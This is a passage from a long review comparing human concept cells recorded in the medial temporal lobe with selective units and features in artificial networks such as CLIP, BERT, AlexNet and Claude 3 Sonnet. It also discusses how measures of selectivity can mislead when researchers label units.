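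Studies with pictures of objects offer evidence for tuning to appearance and for tuning to meaning. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) reports tuning regions for objects, based on 3,173 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) also reports them, on a map made from recordings in the visual cortex instead of a network's activations. By contrast, *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (2026) found that a significant share of the MTL neurons analysed, about 10 per cent, followed the meaning of the objects, and it does not report a significant share that followed their appearance. That contrast rests on few neurons, since only 12 followed meaning for one set of pictures and five for another.

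### Creating an association

Researchers can test the role of association more directly by creating a new one. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) studied 14 patients, pairing a picture that a neuron responded to with one that it did not. One picture showed a person (or occasionally an animal) and the other showed a landmark. They edited the person into the photograph of the landmark, showed patients the composite, and tested whether the patients remembered who had been where. They measured the neuron's responses to the two original pictures before and after this learning.

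One hippocampal neuron fired about 13 times per second when the patient saw a picture of a relative. A picture of the Eiffel Tower left it at its resting rate of just under 4. The patient then saw a picture of the relative in front of the tower once. After that, the picture of the tower alone raised the rate to an average of 7.6.

Of the 51 units that initially responded to a person or landmark, 21 began to respond to the paired picture as well. Chance alone would produce only two or three such units. Fourteen of the 21 had first responded to the person, and the other seven to the landmark. Responses to unpaired pictures hardly changed. Patients needed a median of two trials to learn a pair, and the units' responses changed at about the same time.

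Appearance can't explain these results, because the picture of the Eiffel Tower was the same before and after the pairing. Reminding could explain some of them. Eight of the 21 units responded more slowly to the newly paired picture than to the original one, as they would if the tower first made the patient think of the relative. The other 13 showed no significant delay.

Learning also made these units less informative about which picture was on the screen. Before learning, a decoder using the spikes of one of the 21 units correctly identified 72 per cent of the time which picture of the pair the patient was looking at. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 56 per cent, when chance was 50 per cent. A label such as "the patient's relative" can therefore become incomplete within half an hour.

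About 41 per cent of responsive units picked up the new association, whereas De Falco and colleagues found only about a 4 per cent probability of a shared response to things that patients had long associated. They suggest that most new links fade and only a few become permanent. Ison and colleagues also used a more lenient criterion for a response, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has followed the same neurons for long enough to find out whether most new links fade.

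### An experiment to separate the labels

A decisive experiment would vary resemblance and association independently for the same neuron. The table shows when each label predicts a response.

| Stimulus | Tuned to the person | Tuned to an appearance | Tuned to an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unconnected stranger who looks like the preferred person | No | Yes | No |
| A close associate who looks quite different | No | No | Sometimes |
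| The preferred person's written name | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dissimilar stranger, once the patient has learned of a link | No | No | Often |

The entry "sometimes" is a practical problem. If a neuron has a 4 per cent chance of responding to any one close associate, an experimenter would need to test about 74 associates to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that it responds to, so a few failures would be weak evidence against association. Teaching the patient new links is more efficient, because such a large share of neurons come to respond to the newly linked items. The strangers who look like the preferred person might also remind patients of that person. Researchers would have to ask patients afterwards whether this had happened, and check whether the neuron responded later to those faces.

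*Rocky III* and *Rocky IV* also show why the experimenter should choose the stimuli after finding out what drives the neuron. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) describes a way to do this within a session. A program analyses the neuron's spikes as they occur and selects new stimuli according to how close they are in meaning to those that have already produced a response. Responses measured this way weakened gradually as the stimuli became more distant in meaning, most steeply in the hippocampus.

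This gradual decline seems to conflict with Rey and colleagues' 2018 finding that different pictures usually drove a neuron about equally strongly. But they compared only pictures that had passed the threshold for a response, which would leave out weaker responses. The decline also makes it more plausible that a neuron responds most strongly to one thing and less strongly to similar ones, as defenders of grandmother cells propose.

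Distance in meaning alone can't show whether a neuron is tuned to association or appearance, because things with similar meanings often look alike, as two breeds of dog do. But the same kind of program could select pictures by meaning in one run and by visual resemblance in another, and researchers could then see which measure better predicts the neuron's response to the next picture.

### The same person in two stories

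A neuron's label may also need to include the situation. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or task change. If human neurons did the same, a neuron might respond to Jackie Chan in one memory but not in another.

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine patients. In each session, the researchers chose two people, or sometimes two places, and wrote two short stories about each. Every story had a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, runs into Jackie Chan and receives a compliment on a colourful shirt. Patients went through the four stories and then retold them from memory, repeating this cycle 10 to 15 times.

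Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently depending on the story. The researchers could examine 22 of the 33 while patients retold the stories, and none of these responded differently depending on the story. A decoder using all the recorded units identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time during learning, but the story only 46 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases.

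Rey and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, because failing to find a difference between two responses doesn't show that they are alike. These tests check whether any remaining difference is small enough to disregard, and at least 95 per cent of the comparisons without a significant difference passed. Patients saw the same photograph of the person in both stories, which could have made the responses more alike. But the results were the same when patients retold the stories with no photograph of the person on the screen.

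Niediek and colleagues found a similar separation between a story's contents and its structure. After patients learned a story, the neurons for the people and things in it became active together again during sleep, but not in the order of the story. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons represent whole events. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, argue that some do. Rey and colleagues answer that earlier evidence for such coding includes a comparison based on a single learning trial, which leaves its reliability over time uncertain.

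### Neurons that follow the question

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the question patients answered about a picture, rather than the story around it. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that best answered it. Each session used five questions and four pictures, which the researchers had picked because neurons responded to them in a screening session.

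The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients and tested whether each neuron's firing while a picture was shown depended on the picture, the question or a particular combination of the two. Their threshold was strict enough that only about three neurons of each type would pass by chance.

| What the firing depended on | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 597 | Fired to a biscuit, whatever the question |
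| The question | 200 | Fired to every picture after "Older?" |
| A specific combination | 50 | Fired to a train, but only after "Brighter image?" |

The groups overlap slightly, since 73 of the 597 stimulus neurons also fired more or less depending on the question. One responded to a hamburger after any question, but most strongly after "Last seen in real life?". The number of stimulus neurons is inflated compared with the other groups, because the researchers chose the pictures, but not the questions, for their effect on neurons.

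Both studies suggest that most neurons that respond to a particular person or thing do so regardless of the situation, and that neurons for specific combinations are rare. Rey and colleagues propose that a memory of meeting someone in a certain place consists of joint activity in two groups of neurons, one for the person and one for the place. Bausch and colleagues give a similar account of pictures and questions, and they have some evidence of how the groups might become linked. During the experiment, spikes from stimulus neurons in the entorhinal cortex tended to precede spikes from context neurons in the hippocampus by about 40 milliseconds. This pattern was absent beforehand and persisted afterwards. However, this evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons in four patients.

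The studies differ in how often they found an effect of context. In the hippocampus and amygdala, which both teams recorded, 54 of Bausch and colleagues' 389 stimulus neurons (14 per cent) also changed their firing with the question. At that rate, Rey and colleagues should have found four or five such units among their 33, and had about a 5 per cent chance of finding one or none. The number of trials may explain some of this gap. Bausch and colleagues showed each picture about 30 times with each question, while Rey and colleagues presented each story 10 to 15 times and so were more likely to miss small effects.

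The disagreement is larger for the remaining neurons. In the same two regions, nearly 5 per cent of the neurons that didn't distinguish between Bausch's pictures did distinguish between the questions. At that rate, about 33 of the 704 units that didn't distinguish between people or places in Rey's study would have changed with the story during learning, but none did. Rey's test may have been stricter than it appears, because about seven units should have passed by chance at the stated threshold of 1 per cent.

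The two teams also mean different things by "context". Bausch's questions determined what patients had to do with each picture, and the same question recurred with every picture. Rey's stories gave each person a setting but didn't change the patient's task. A neuron that responds to the task could be active throughout one of Bausch's trials but respond no differently from one of Rey's stories to another. A neuron that responds to the Iguazu waterfalls might fire when the waterfalls appeared but stop before Jackie Chan appeared, which is when Rey and colleagues measured the response. An experiment that varied both the story and the task for the same neurons would show whether this explains the difference between the teams' results.

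The usual screening session would miss most neurons whose firing depends on the task. Patients do the same task with every picture, typically reporting whether it shows a person, so such a neuron would probably not fire more to one picture than to another. Researchers would record it as unresponsive, even though its firing might show exactly what the patient was trying to do.

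## Do artificial networks contain units like concept cells?

Researchers can present millions of images to every unit in an artificial network, so they don't have to guess which hundred to show. They can also return to the same unit years later. In 2021, Goh and colleagues used this access to look for counterparts of the Halle Berry neuron in CLIP.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet, so that each image would match its own caption better than other captions. Goh and colleagues studied the image network, mainly a layer near its end. When they report that a unit responds to a name, the network was given a picture of the written name, much as patients see names on a screen.

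"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares CLIP's Spider-Man unit with the Halle Berry neuron. The unit responded to Spider-Man in photographs, comic-book drawings and written words, and the neuron had responded to Berry in the same three forms. The paper also includes a unit from an older image classifier that responds to photographs of faces but not to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's unit clearly has more in common with the neuron than the older unit does. But the comparison relies on matched examples. It doesn't use a shared criterion for what counts as a response, or the invariance test that Quian Quiroga's team used in 2005.

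### How the researchers chose the labels

Goh and colleagues began with three quick ways to find out what activates a unit. One was feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the unit's activation, until the image shows an exaggerated version of what the unit responds to. They also looked at which images in a large collection, and which English words written out as pictures, activated the unit most.

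The researchers checked 50 units and judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent uninterpretable. With such a small sample, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. "Interpretable" is also a weak standard, since it means only that the researchers could find a sensible label, not that the unit responds to only one thing.

The quick methods show only what activates a unit most strongly, so the team examined a few units more thoroughly. They divided each unit's range of activation into equal steps, from the most negative to the most positive, and collected the same number of images from each step. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. The team had to search millions of images to find enough for the extreme steps.

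The team labelled about 650 images for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90 per cent of the images that raised its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the unit more weakly.

This procedure measures how often the label fits when the unit is strongly active, but not how often the unit is active when the label fits. If the unit failed to respond to half of all photographs of Trump, the sample would contain hardly any of those photographs, because they would be among the vast number of images with activations near zero. Goh and colleagues therefore also searched the web for photographs of named politicians and other public figures giving speeches, and measured the unit's response to each person. This is closer to what neuroscientists do with patients, and it has the same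 weakness, because the result depends on which people the researchers think to test.

A label that fits a unit's strongest activations may not fit its moderate ones, which are far more common. One unit responds most strongly to the word "Ghana" and to African flags, country names and other national symbols. Researchers labelled more than 400 images for this unit and found that its moderate activations mostly followed the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a unit for a region and miss this pattern.

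### Mike Pence, *Friends* and spiders

In one respect, the Trump unit fits Bowers and Page's definition of a grandmother cell better than the neurons recorded in patients do. It responds most strongly to Trump and more weakly to his associates, whereas those neurons often respond about equally to several things. The unit also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats, which look nothing like Trump, so appearance alone can't explain its responses.

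But "Trump, and to a lesser extent his associates" is still an incomplete description of the unit. Pictures from web searches for "black rights" and "gay rights" pushed its activation about three to six standard deviations below zero. The unit may therefore represent something broader, such as a position in American politics, with Trump at one end. However, the network sets negative values to zero before passing them on, so later steps receive the same value from this unit for a picture of a rainbow flag as for any other picture that leaves it inactive.

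Goh and colleagues found no unit specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television show *Friends* that responds to her. The Aniston neuron in the human brain also fired to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, so *Friends* might be the better label for that neuron too.

The Spider-Man unit responds to Peter Parker, the character's secret identity, and to heroes and villains from the films and comics, which all belong to one theme. But it also responds to ordinary spiders, as if a human Halle Berry neuron also responded to raspberries. The link may come from the spider imagery in the comics or from the shared word. Other units in CLIP seem to group things by wording alone, including one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though Goh and colleagues have not ruled out coincidence.

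They decided against calling these units grandmother cells because the units also respond to associated things. They also avoided "concept neurons", which they thought might encourage people to overinterpret the units. They prefer to think of a unit as responding to a topic.

### What CLIP recognises without a dedicated unit

CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise. Goh and colleagues found a Trump unit in every version of CLIP they examined, but the other people with units varied between versions. They think a person is more likely to have a unit if that person appears often in the training images and provokes strong reactions. CLIP's data dates from 2019, and they suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton unit.

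CLIP represents everyone else by combining units, often related ones. The Trump unit, for example, helps represent Pence. CLIP also combines units to represent emotions. When the team traced which image units help match a picture to the caption "I feel bored", they found mainly a unit for relaxation and a unit for grumpiness. "Surprised" combined units for celebration and shock. These examples fit a sparse distributed code, but the raw results were messier, because they included units that respond to fragments of words, which the team removed.

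Some of CLIP's abilities have not been traced to particular units. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI notes that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco unit, nor any obvious combination of units such as "California" and "city". They believe the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated structure. A search for selective units would therefore have missed CLIP's ability to recognise San Francisco.

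CLIP also confuses written words with the objects they name. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7 per cent. In a larger test, they added the word "trash" to 1,000 photographs, changing less than 8 per cent of the pixels on average, and CLIP classified 95.4 per cent of them as waste containers. People can read a label on a dog without mistaking the dog for what the label names, and the patients' neurons distinguish words from pictures to some extent. These tests measure the whole network's output, so they don't show how much any one unit contributes to the error.

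### Selective units in language models

A well-known early example in a language model is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all the units. The researchers inferred that this unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The figures don't establish this, because the other 4,095 units might do nearly as well without it. When the researchers fixed the unit's value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes included praise.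 The discovery didn't show that networks usually represent a concept with a single unit, because sentiment is unusually useful for predicting reviews and the researchers noticed the unit through a classifier designed to rely on few units.

Recent searches cover many more concepts. To find the Obama unit in Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues put the name into prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and measured how far each unit's activation departed from its average on 399 neutral prompts. They then ranked the units by a score:

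score = (average activation)² / standard deviation across the prompts

Activations here are in standard deviations from the neutral average. A unit that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The score is therefore higher for units that respond both strongly and consistently.

When the search was repeated for 200 well-known people, places and other entities, the top-ranked unit was in the first six of the model's 28 layers in 99 per cent of cases. Concept cells, by contrast, come late in visual processing, and the CLIP units are near the end of the image network. This is probably because a prompt already contains Obama's name, whereas an image network first has to identify the person in the picture. The top unit for Paris was also largely the same across languages, which is a narrower form of invariance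 than responding to both a face and a name.

Some unit has to come first in any ranking, so a top-ranked unit is not necessarily an Obama unit. The score also compares prompts about Obama with neutral prompts rather than with prompts about other people, so a unit that responds to American presidents in general could rank first. Yona and colleagues therefore tested 200 units by reversing each one's output. For 131 of them, this damaged recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model more generally. They also searched six other models and again found candidates in early layers, but the effects of intervening were weaker and less consistent.

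*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses a measure that does compare one concept with others, called average precision. It ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a unit. For each sentence about the concept, it calculates what share of the sentences ranked at least that high are about the concept, and then it averages these shares. For example, if two of five sentences are about the concept and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The method selects the highest-scoring units for each concept, so it too finds "concept-selective" units even if none is very selective.

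*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) extends the search to models of tabular data. It proposes using information theory to measure separately how salient a concept is in a unit's activity and how selective the unit is for that concept. The distinction is useful because a unit can carry equally strong signals about two concepts.

Other researchers have looked for units that respond to both pictures and text in language models that accept images. A vision system can be connected to a language model that learned only from text, without changing the language model's weights. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes units in such a language model that respond to particular image content and make related words more likely in the output. So a language model doesn't have to learn from pictures to have units that respond to them.

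*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that some units in a vision-language model respond mainly to images, some mainly to text, and some strongly to both. In most of the cases examined, the image and text that activated a unit of the third kind had a consistent meaning. One such unit responds to pictures of doughnuts and to words about them. This resembles a concept cell's response to a picture and a name, but doughnuts are a category, which is a less demanding case than a single person.

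### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers suspected that CLIP might store San Francisco as a direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found directions for San Francisco and many of its landmarks in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best known is the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge.

They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they trained on Claude's activations. It takes the activations from a middle layer and turns them into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number measures the strength of one feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

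rebuilt activations = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ is its direction in Claude's activation space. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with few features. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features.

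The bridge feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to photographs of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. The team also tested it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every case it was the most active feature on average. In CLIP's image network, by contrast, Goh and colleagues found no sign that words in non-Latin scripts activated units for their meanings. The bridge feature's range of effective stimuli resembles that of the multi-unit that responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and to its name.

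Unlike a concept cell, the bridge feature is a unit in the autoencoder, and Claude itself need not have a unit for the bridge. The feature is a weighted sum of many of Claude's activations, like the two-unit sum that revealed Frenchness in the example at the start. Finding it shows that some combination of Claude's activations tracks the bridge, but not that Claude has a localist code, because a distributed code can also contain such combinations.

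To check whether the features simply copied individual units, Templeton and colleagues compared each feature in a random sample from their smallest autoencoder with every unit in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, the best-matching unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post about the work, objects that 0.3 is far higher than a simulation of unrelated signals produces. The features are not independent of individual units, but a correlation of 0.3 means the best unit accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in a feature. The bridge feature comes from the largest autoencoder, so this comparison doesn't show whether it has an unusually close match.

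The same post argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is misleading. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature. The label fitted very well for the text that activated it most strongly. Text that activated it more weakly included passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that fewer than 10 per cent of the feature's activations are strong enough for the label to fit, and that a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge.

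Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That justifies naming a feature after its strong activations, but not ignoring its weaker ones. Neuroscientists make a similar choice when they count only responses more than five standard deviations above baseline. A concept cell might also look less specific if they could measure its weaker responses as precisely as those of an artificial feature.

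Sparseness is also hard to compare. On average, fewer than 300 features are active for each word or piece of a word. About 12 million features in the largest autoencoder were active at least once in a sample of ten million such pieces, so the average *a* among them is below 0.003 per cent, far lower than the 0.06 per cent that Magyar and Collins estimated for the quiet majority of hippocampal neurons. But the autoencoder figure depends on the researchers' method as much as on Claude, because the training rewards sparseness directly and the stimuli are pieces of ordinary text rather than distinct people and objects.

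The number of features in an autoencoder also affects how finely it divides concepts. For the same Claude model, an autoencoder with about a million features had one for San Francisco, the next size up had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The answer to Plaut and McClelland's question about which tulips deserve their own unit therefore depends on how many features the researchers train. Even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

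### Comparing networks with the hippocampus

If CLIP's units resemble concept cells, its activations might also resemble activity in the hippocampus. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) tested this with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Five healthy people had each viewed 50 test images 35 times. For each pair of images, the researchers calculated how much the activity patterns differed in the brain and in each of 15 networks. A network matches the brain well if the pairs that produce different patterns in the network also produce different patterns in the brain.

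Four of the networks were multimodal, meaning they were trained on images together with text or sound. Eight were trained on images alone, and three process text. The multimodal group matched the hippocampus significantly better than either of the other groups did. No difference between two individual networks was significant, including the one between CLIP and a standard image classifier. The groups are also less varied than they appear, because six of the eight image networks came from just two projects. The text networks were at a disadvantage because they received only a short label for each image.

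The hippocampal signal was very weak. Across the whole hippocampus, the average correlation between participants was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. Choksi and colleagues therefore used only the 30 voxels with the strongest responses, the number at which agreement between participants peaked. The multimodal networks matched these voxels about as well as participants matched one another, but this was not a demanding standard because participants agreed only modestly.

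Each voxel also combines the activity of many neurons, so the result can't show that any one of them resembles a CLIP unit. And because the participants saw only photographs, the experiment didn't test the property that prompted the comparison, responding to both a picture and a name.

Networks that learn from images and text may match the brain better simply because they contain both kinds of information. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues controlled for this in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*. They recorded from electrodes inside the brain and looked for sites where a multimodal network predicted the recordings better than a vision network, a language network, and a simple combination of the two. This is a stricter test of whether a site integrates vision and language, although the electrodes don't isolate single neurons.

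Researchers have begun to compare language models with single neurons. *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, the abstract of a University of Oxford talk, describes recordings from hundreds of neurons in the human hippocampus while people listened to stories. Patterns across the neurons matched the language model BERT better than Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. BERT's numbers for "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about money. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes a mechanism for this context dependence, in which the response to a word combines with weighted responses to the words around it.

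This finding is compatible with the experiment in which neurons for Jackie Chan responded alike in two different stories. Jackie Chan is the same person in both stories, whereas the meaning of "bank" can change with the sentence. The experiment with stories also tested neurons chosen for their response to one person or place, while the comparison with BERT used patterns over many neurons. A population can represent meanings in context even if some of its members respond to one person regardless of the story.

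The closest human parallel to the bridge feature's range of languages comes from bilingual people. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (2026) describes hippocampal neurons in a small group of people who speak English and Spanish equally well. Some appear to be "translation neurons", whose responses to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra", are correlated. A translation neuron can still respond to hundreds of words. To show that one is selective for earth, researchers would also have to show that it does not respond to most other words in either language.

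## How can a test of selectivity mislead about an artificial unit?

Researchers usually name an artificial unit after the inputs that activate it most, or after a category for which it gets a high score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives three conditions that would justify labelling a unit "blue". Its activation should be high whenever the current word is "blue", it should be close to zero otherwise, and changing it should make the network more or less likely to produce words related to blue. The first two conditions concern selectivity, and many common measures check only one of them properly. A unit can therefore get a nearly perfect score even when most of the inputs that activate it have nothing to do with its name.

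### One unit and several scores

The simplest test is to collect a unit's top-activating examples, often the top ten, and look for something they share. Precision turns this into a number. It is the share of the inputs above some threshold that belong to a given class, such as pictures of lamps. Class-conditional mean selectivity compares the unit's average activation for the class, mA, with its average for everything else, mB:

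mean selectivity = (mA − mB) / (mA + mB)

A score of 0 means that the unit has no preference, and 1 means that it is silent for everything outside the class. Another measure is the area under the ROC curve, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues used for concept cells. The strictest test requires every member of the class to activate the unit more than any input outside it does.

Suppose a unit either fires (activation 1) or stays silent (activation 0), and a researcher tests it on 50,000 images, 50 of which show lamps. It fires for 40 of the lamp images and for 1 per cent of the other 49,950 images, or about 500 of them.

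| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Lamps with all the images that make the unit fire | 0.07 |
| Mean selectivity | Average activation for lamps and for other images | 0.98 |
| ROC area | A random lamp with a random other image | 0.90 |
| No-overlap test | Every lamp with every other image | Fail |

The unit's average response is 0.8 to lamp images and 0.01 to other images, so its mean selectivity is 0.79 divided by 0.81, or 0.98. But only 40 of the roughly 540 images that make the unit fire show lamps. A lamp detector based on this unit would give about 12 false alarms for every lamp it detected.

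The scores differ because lamps are rare. Mean selectivity and the ROC area treat lamps and other images as two separate groups, so neither depends on the groups' sizes. If the researcher had used 50 lamps and 50 other images, both scores would be unchanged, but precision, the share of the unit's firings that are for lamps, would be 99 per cent. Precision therefore depends on the collection of images as well as the unit, and it is informative only if lamps are about as common in that collection as they are where the network will be used.

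Concept cells raise the same problem. In the session with the Aniston neuron, a neuron with the lamp unit's firing rates would respond to five or six of the seven pictures of Aniston alone and probably to no more than one of the other 80 pictures. Its ROC area would be 0.90, close to the median of 0.94 for the invariant units reported in 2005. Some of those units had much lower areas. The supplement to the 2005 study, Quian Quiroga's *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a unit recorded on the same wire as the Aniston neuron. It fired to pictures of the basketball player Kobe Bryant but also to other images, and its area was 0.78.

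Top-activating examples can hide the problem. Real activations vary in strength, and if lamps produced the strongest ones, the top ten images would all show lamps. A researcher who looked only at those would never see the 500 others. Goh and colleagues avoided this with CLIP's Trump unit by labelling images from its whole range of activation.

### Object detectors in image networks

By 2017, researchers had reported units for lamps, lighthouses and many other things in networks trained to classify images. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), Bowers took these reports as evidence that deep networks often learn localist codes. In 2020, he and four colleagues examined the units more closely and reached a different conclusion.

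Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded 5,210 units in the last three layers before the output, using 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. No unit passed the no-overlap test. In the last of the three layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most.

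One unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly. Its mean selectivity was 0.92, meaning the average Monarch activated it about 24 times as strongly as the average other image. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75, and this one met that standard. But those 59 images were 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarch images in the collection, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

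A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also many more other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = share of the class above the threshold + share of other images below it − 1

The unit's best informedness was 0.82, at the low threshold. The paper reports that more than 99 per cent of the images that activated the unit at that threshold showed something other than a Monarch, though its other figures imply slightly under 99 per cent. At the high threshold, the unit missed nearly all the Monarchs. Across the whole network, the best result without false alarms came from another Monarch unit, but only 8 per cent of Monarch images activated it more than every image without a Monarch did.

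Which units were the most selective also depended on the measure. Across units, precision and mean selectivity had a correlation of only 0.38, and neither correlated above 0.15 with informedness.

Mean selectivity is especially unreliable. If a unit responds to a single photograph of a Monarch and to nothing else, its mean activation for other images is zero, so it gets a perfect score of 1. A unit with an activation of 0.9 for every Monarch and 0.8 for every other image passes the no-overlap test, but its mean selectivity is only 0.06. One AlexNet unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top-activating images was orangutans, at 14 per cent.

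Bowers had also cited images made by feature visualisation. Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers. For fewer than 5 per cent of the hidden units tested, at least 80 per cent of people saw a familiar object in the images. Even for those units, the object often didn't match the unit's other results. For one unit, volunteers saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the category with the highest mean selectivity was computer monitors.

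Another method, Network Dissection, compares the part of an image that activates a unit with the part that people have labelled as, for example, a bus. Its score, intersection over union, is the area the two parts share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8 per cent of their area. Gale and colleagues examined 49 units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in later networks. For every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most were not in a bus category.

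Some of those images may still have contained buses. The collection gives each photograph only one category, so a street scene filed under "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if a bus fills half the picture. A unit that responded perfectly to orange and black wing patterns would also fail as a Monarch detector, and Gale and colleagues suggest that their Monarch unit follows some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs. Their results are strong evidence that AlexNet's hidden units don't detect the categories it was trained to name, but much weaker evidence that the units have no consistent meaning.

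### One unit, three convincing descriptions

The choice of inputs can change a unit's apparent meaning even when the measure stays the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each unit they examined, they read the ten sentences that activated it most within a collection.

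Unit 221 in BERT's final layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when it was tested on the Quora questions. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had searched only one of these collections would have found its pattern convincing.

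To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that activated a unit, 27 of 33 sets that lay furthest along a random direction in BERT's activation space, and 4 of 29 sets chosen at random. The units were therefore no easier to interpret than arbitrary combinations of units. On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

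Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. But the four collections occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences at the far end of a given direction differ between collections. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Norway have a lot in common, as do the ten northernmost in Chile, but a reader couldn't learn what "north" means from either list.

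The annotators contributed to the illusion too. One found 56 patterns per hundred sets, while another found 160, sometimes seeing several in one set.

The top ten sentences from two collections had overlapping ranges of activation in only 38 per cent of cases, so one collection usually activated a unit more strongly than the other. One could therefore object to the comparison between collections, because the weaker pattern might be a partial response to something that the stronger collection shows more clearly. But a researcher with only the weaker collection could not know this.

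Some units did track the same word in all four collections. The study tested whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9 per cent in all four. The second figure is small but far above chance, so testing several collections can separate a stable meaning from one specific to a single collection. The study used only one activation per unit for each sentence, mainly from the final layer, so its figures may not apply to units that respond to individual words.

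### Descriptions written and graded by language models

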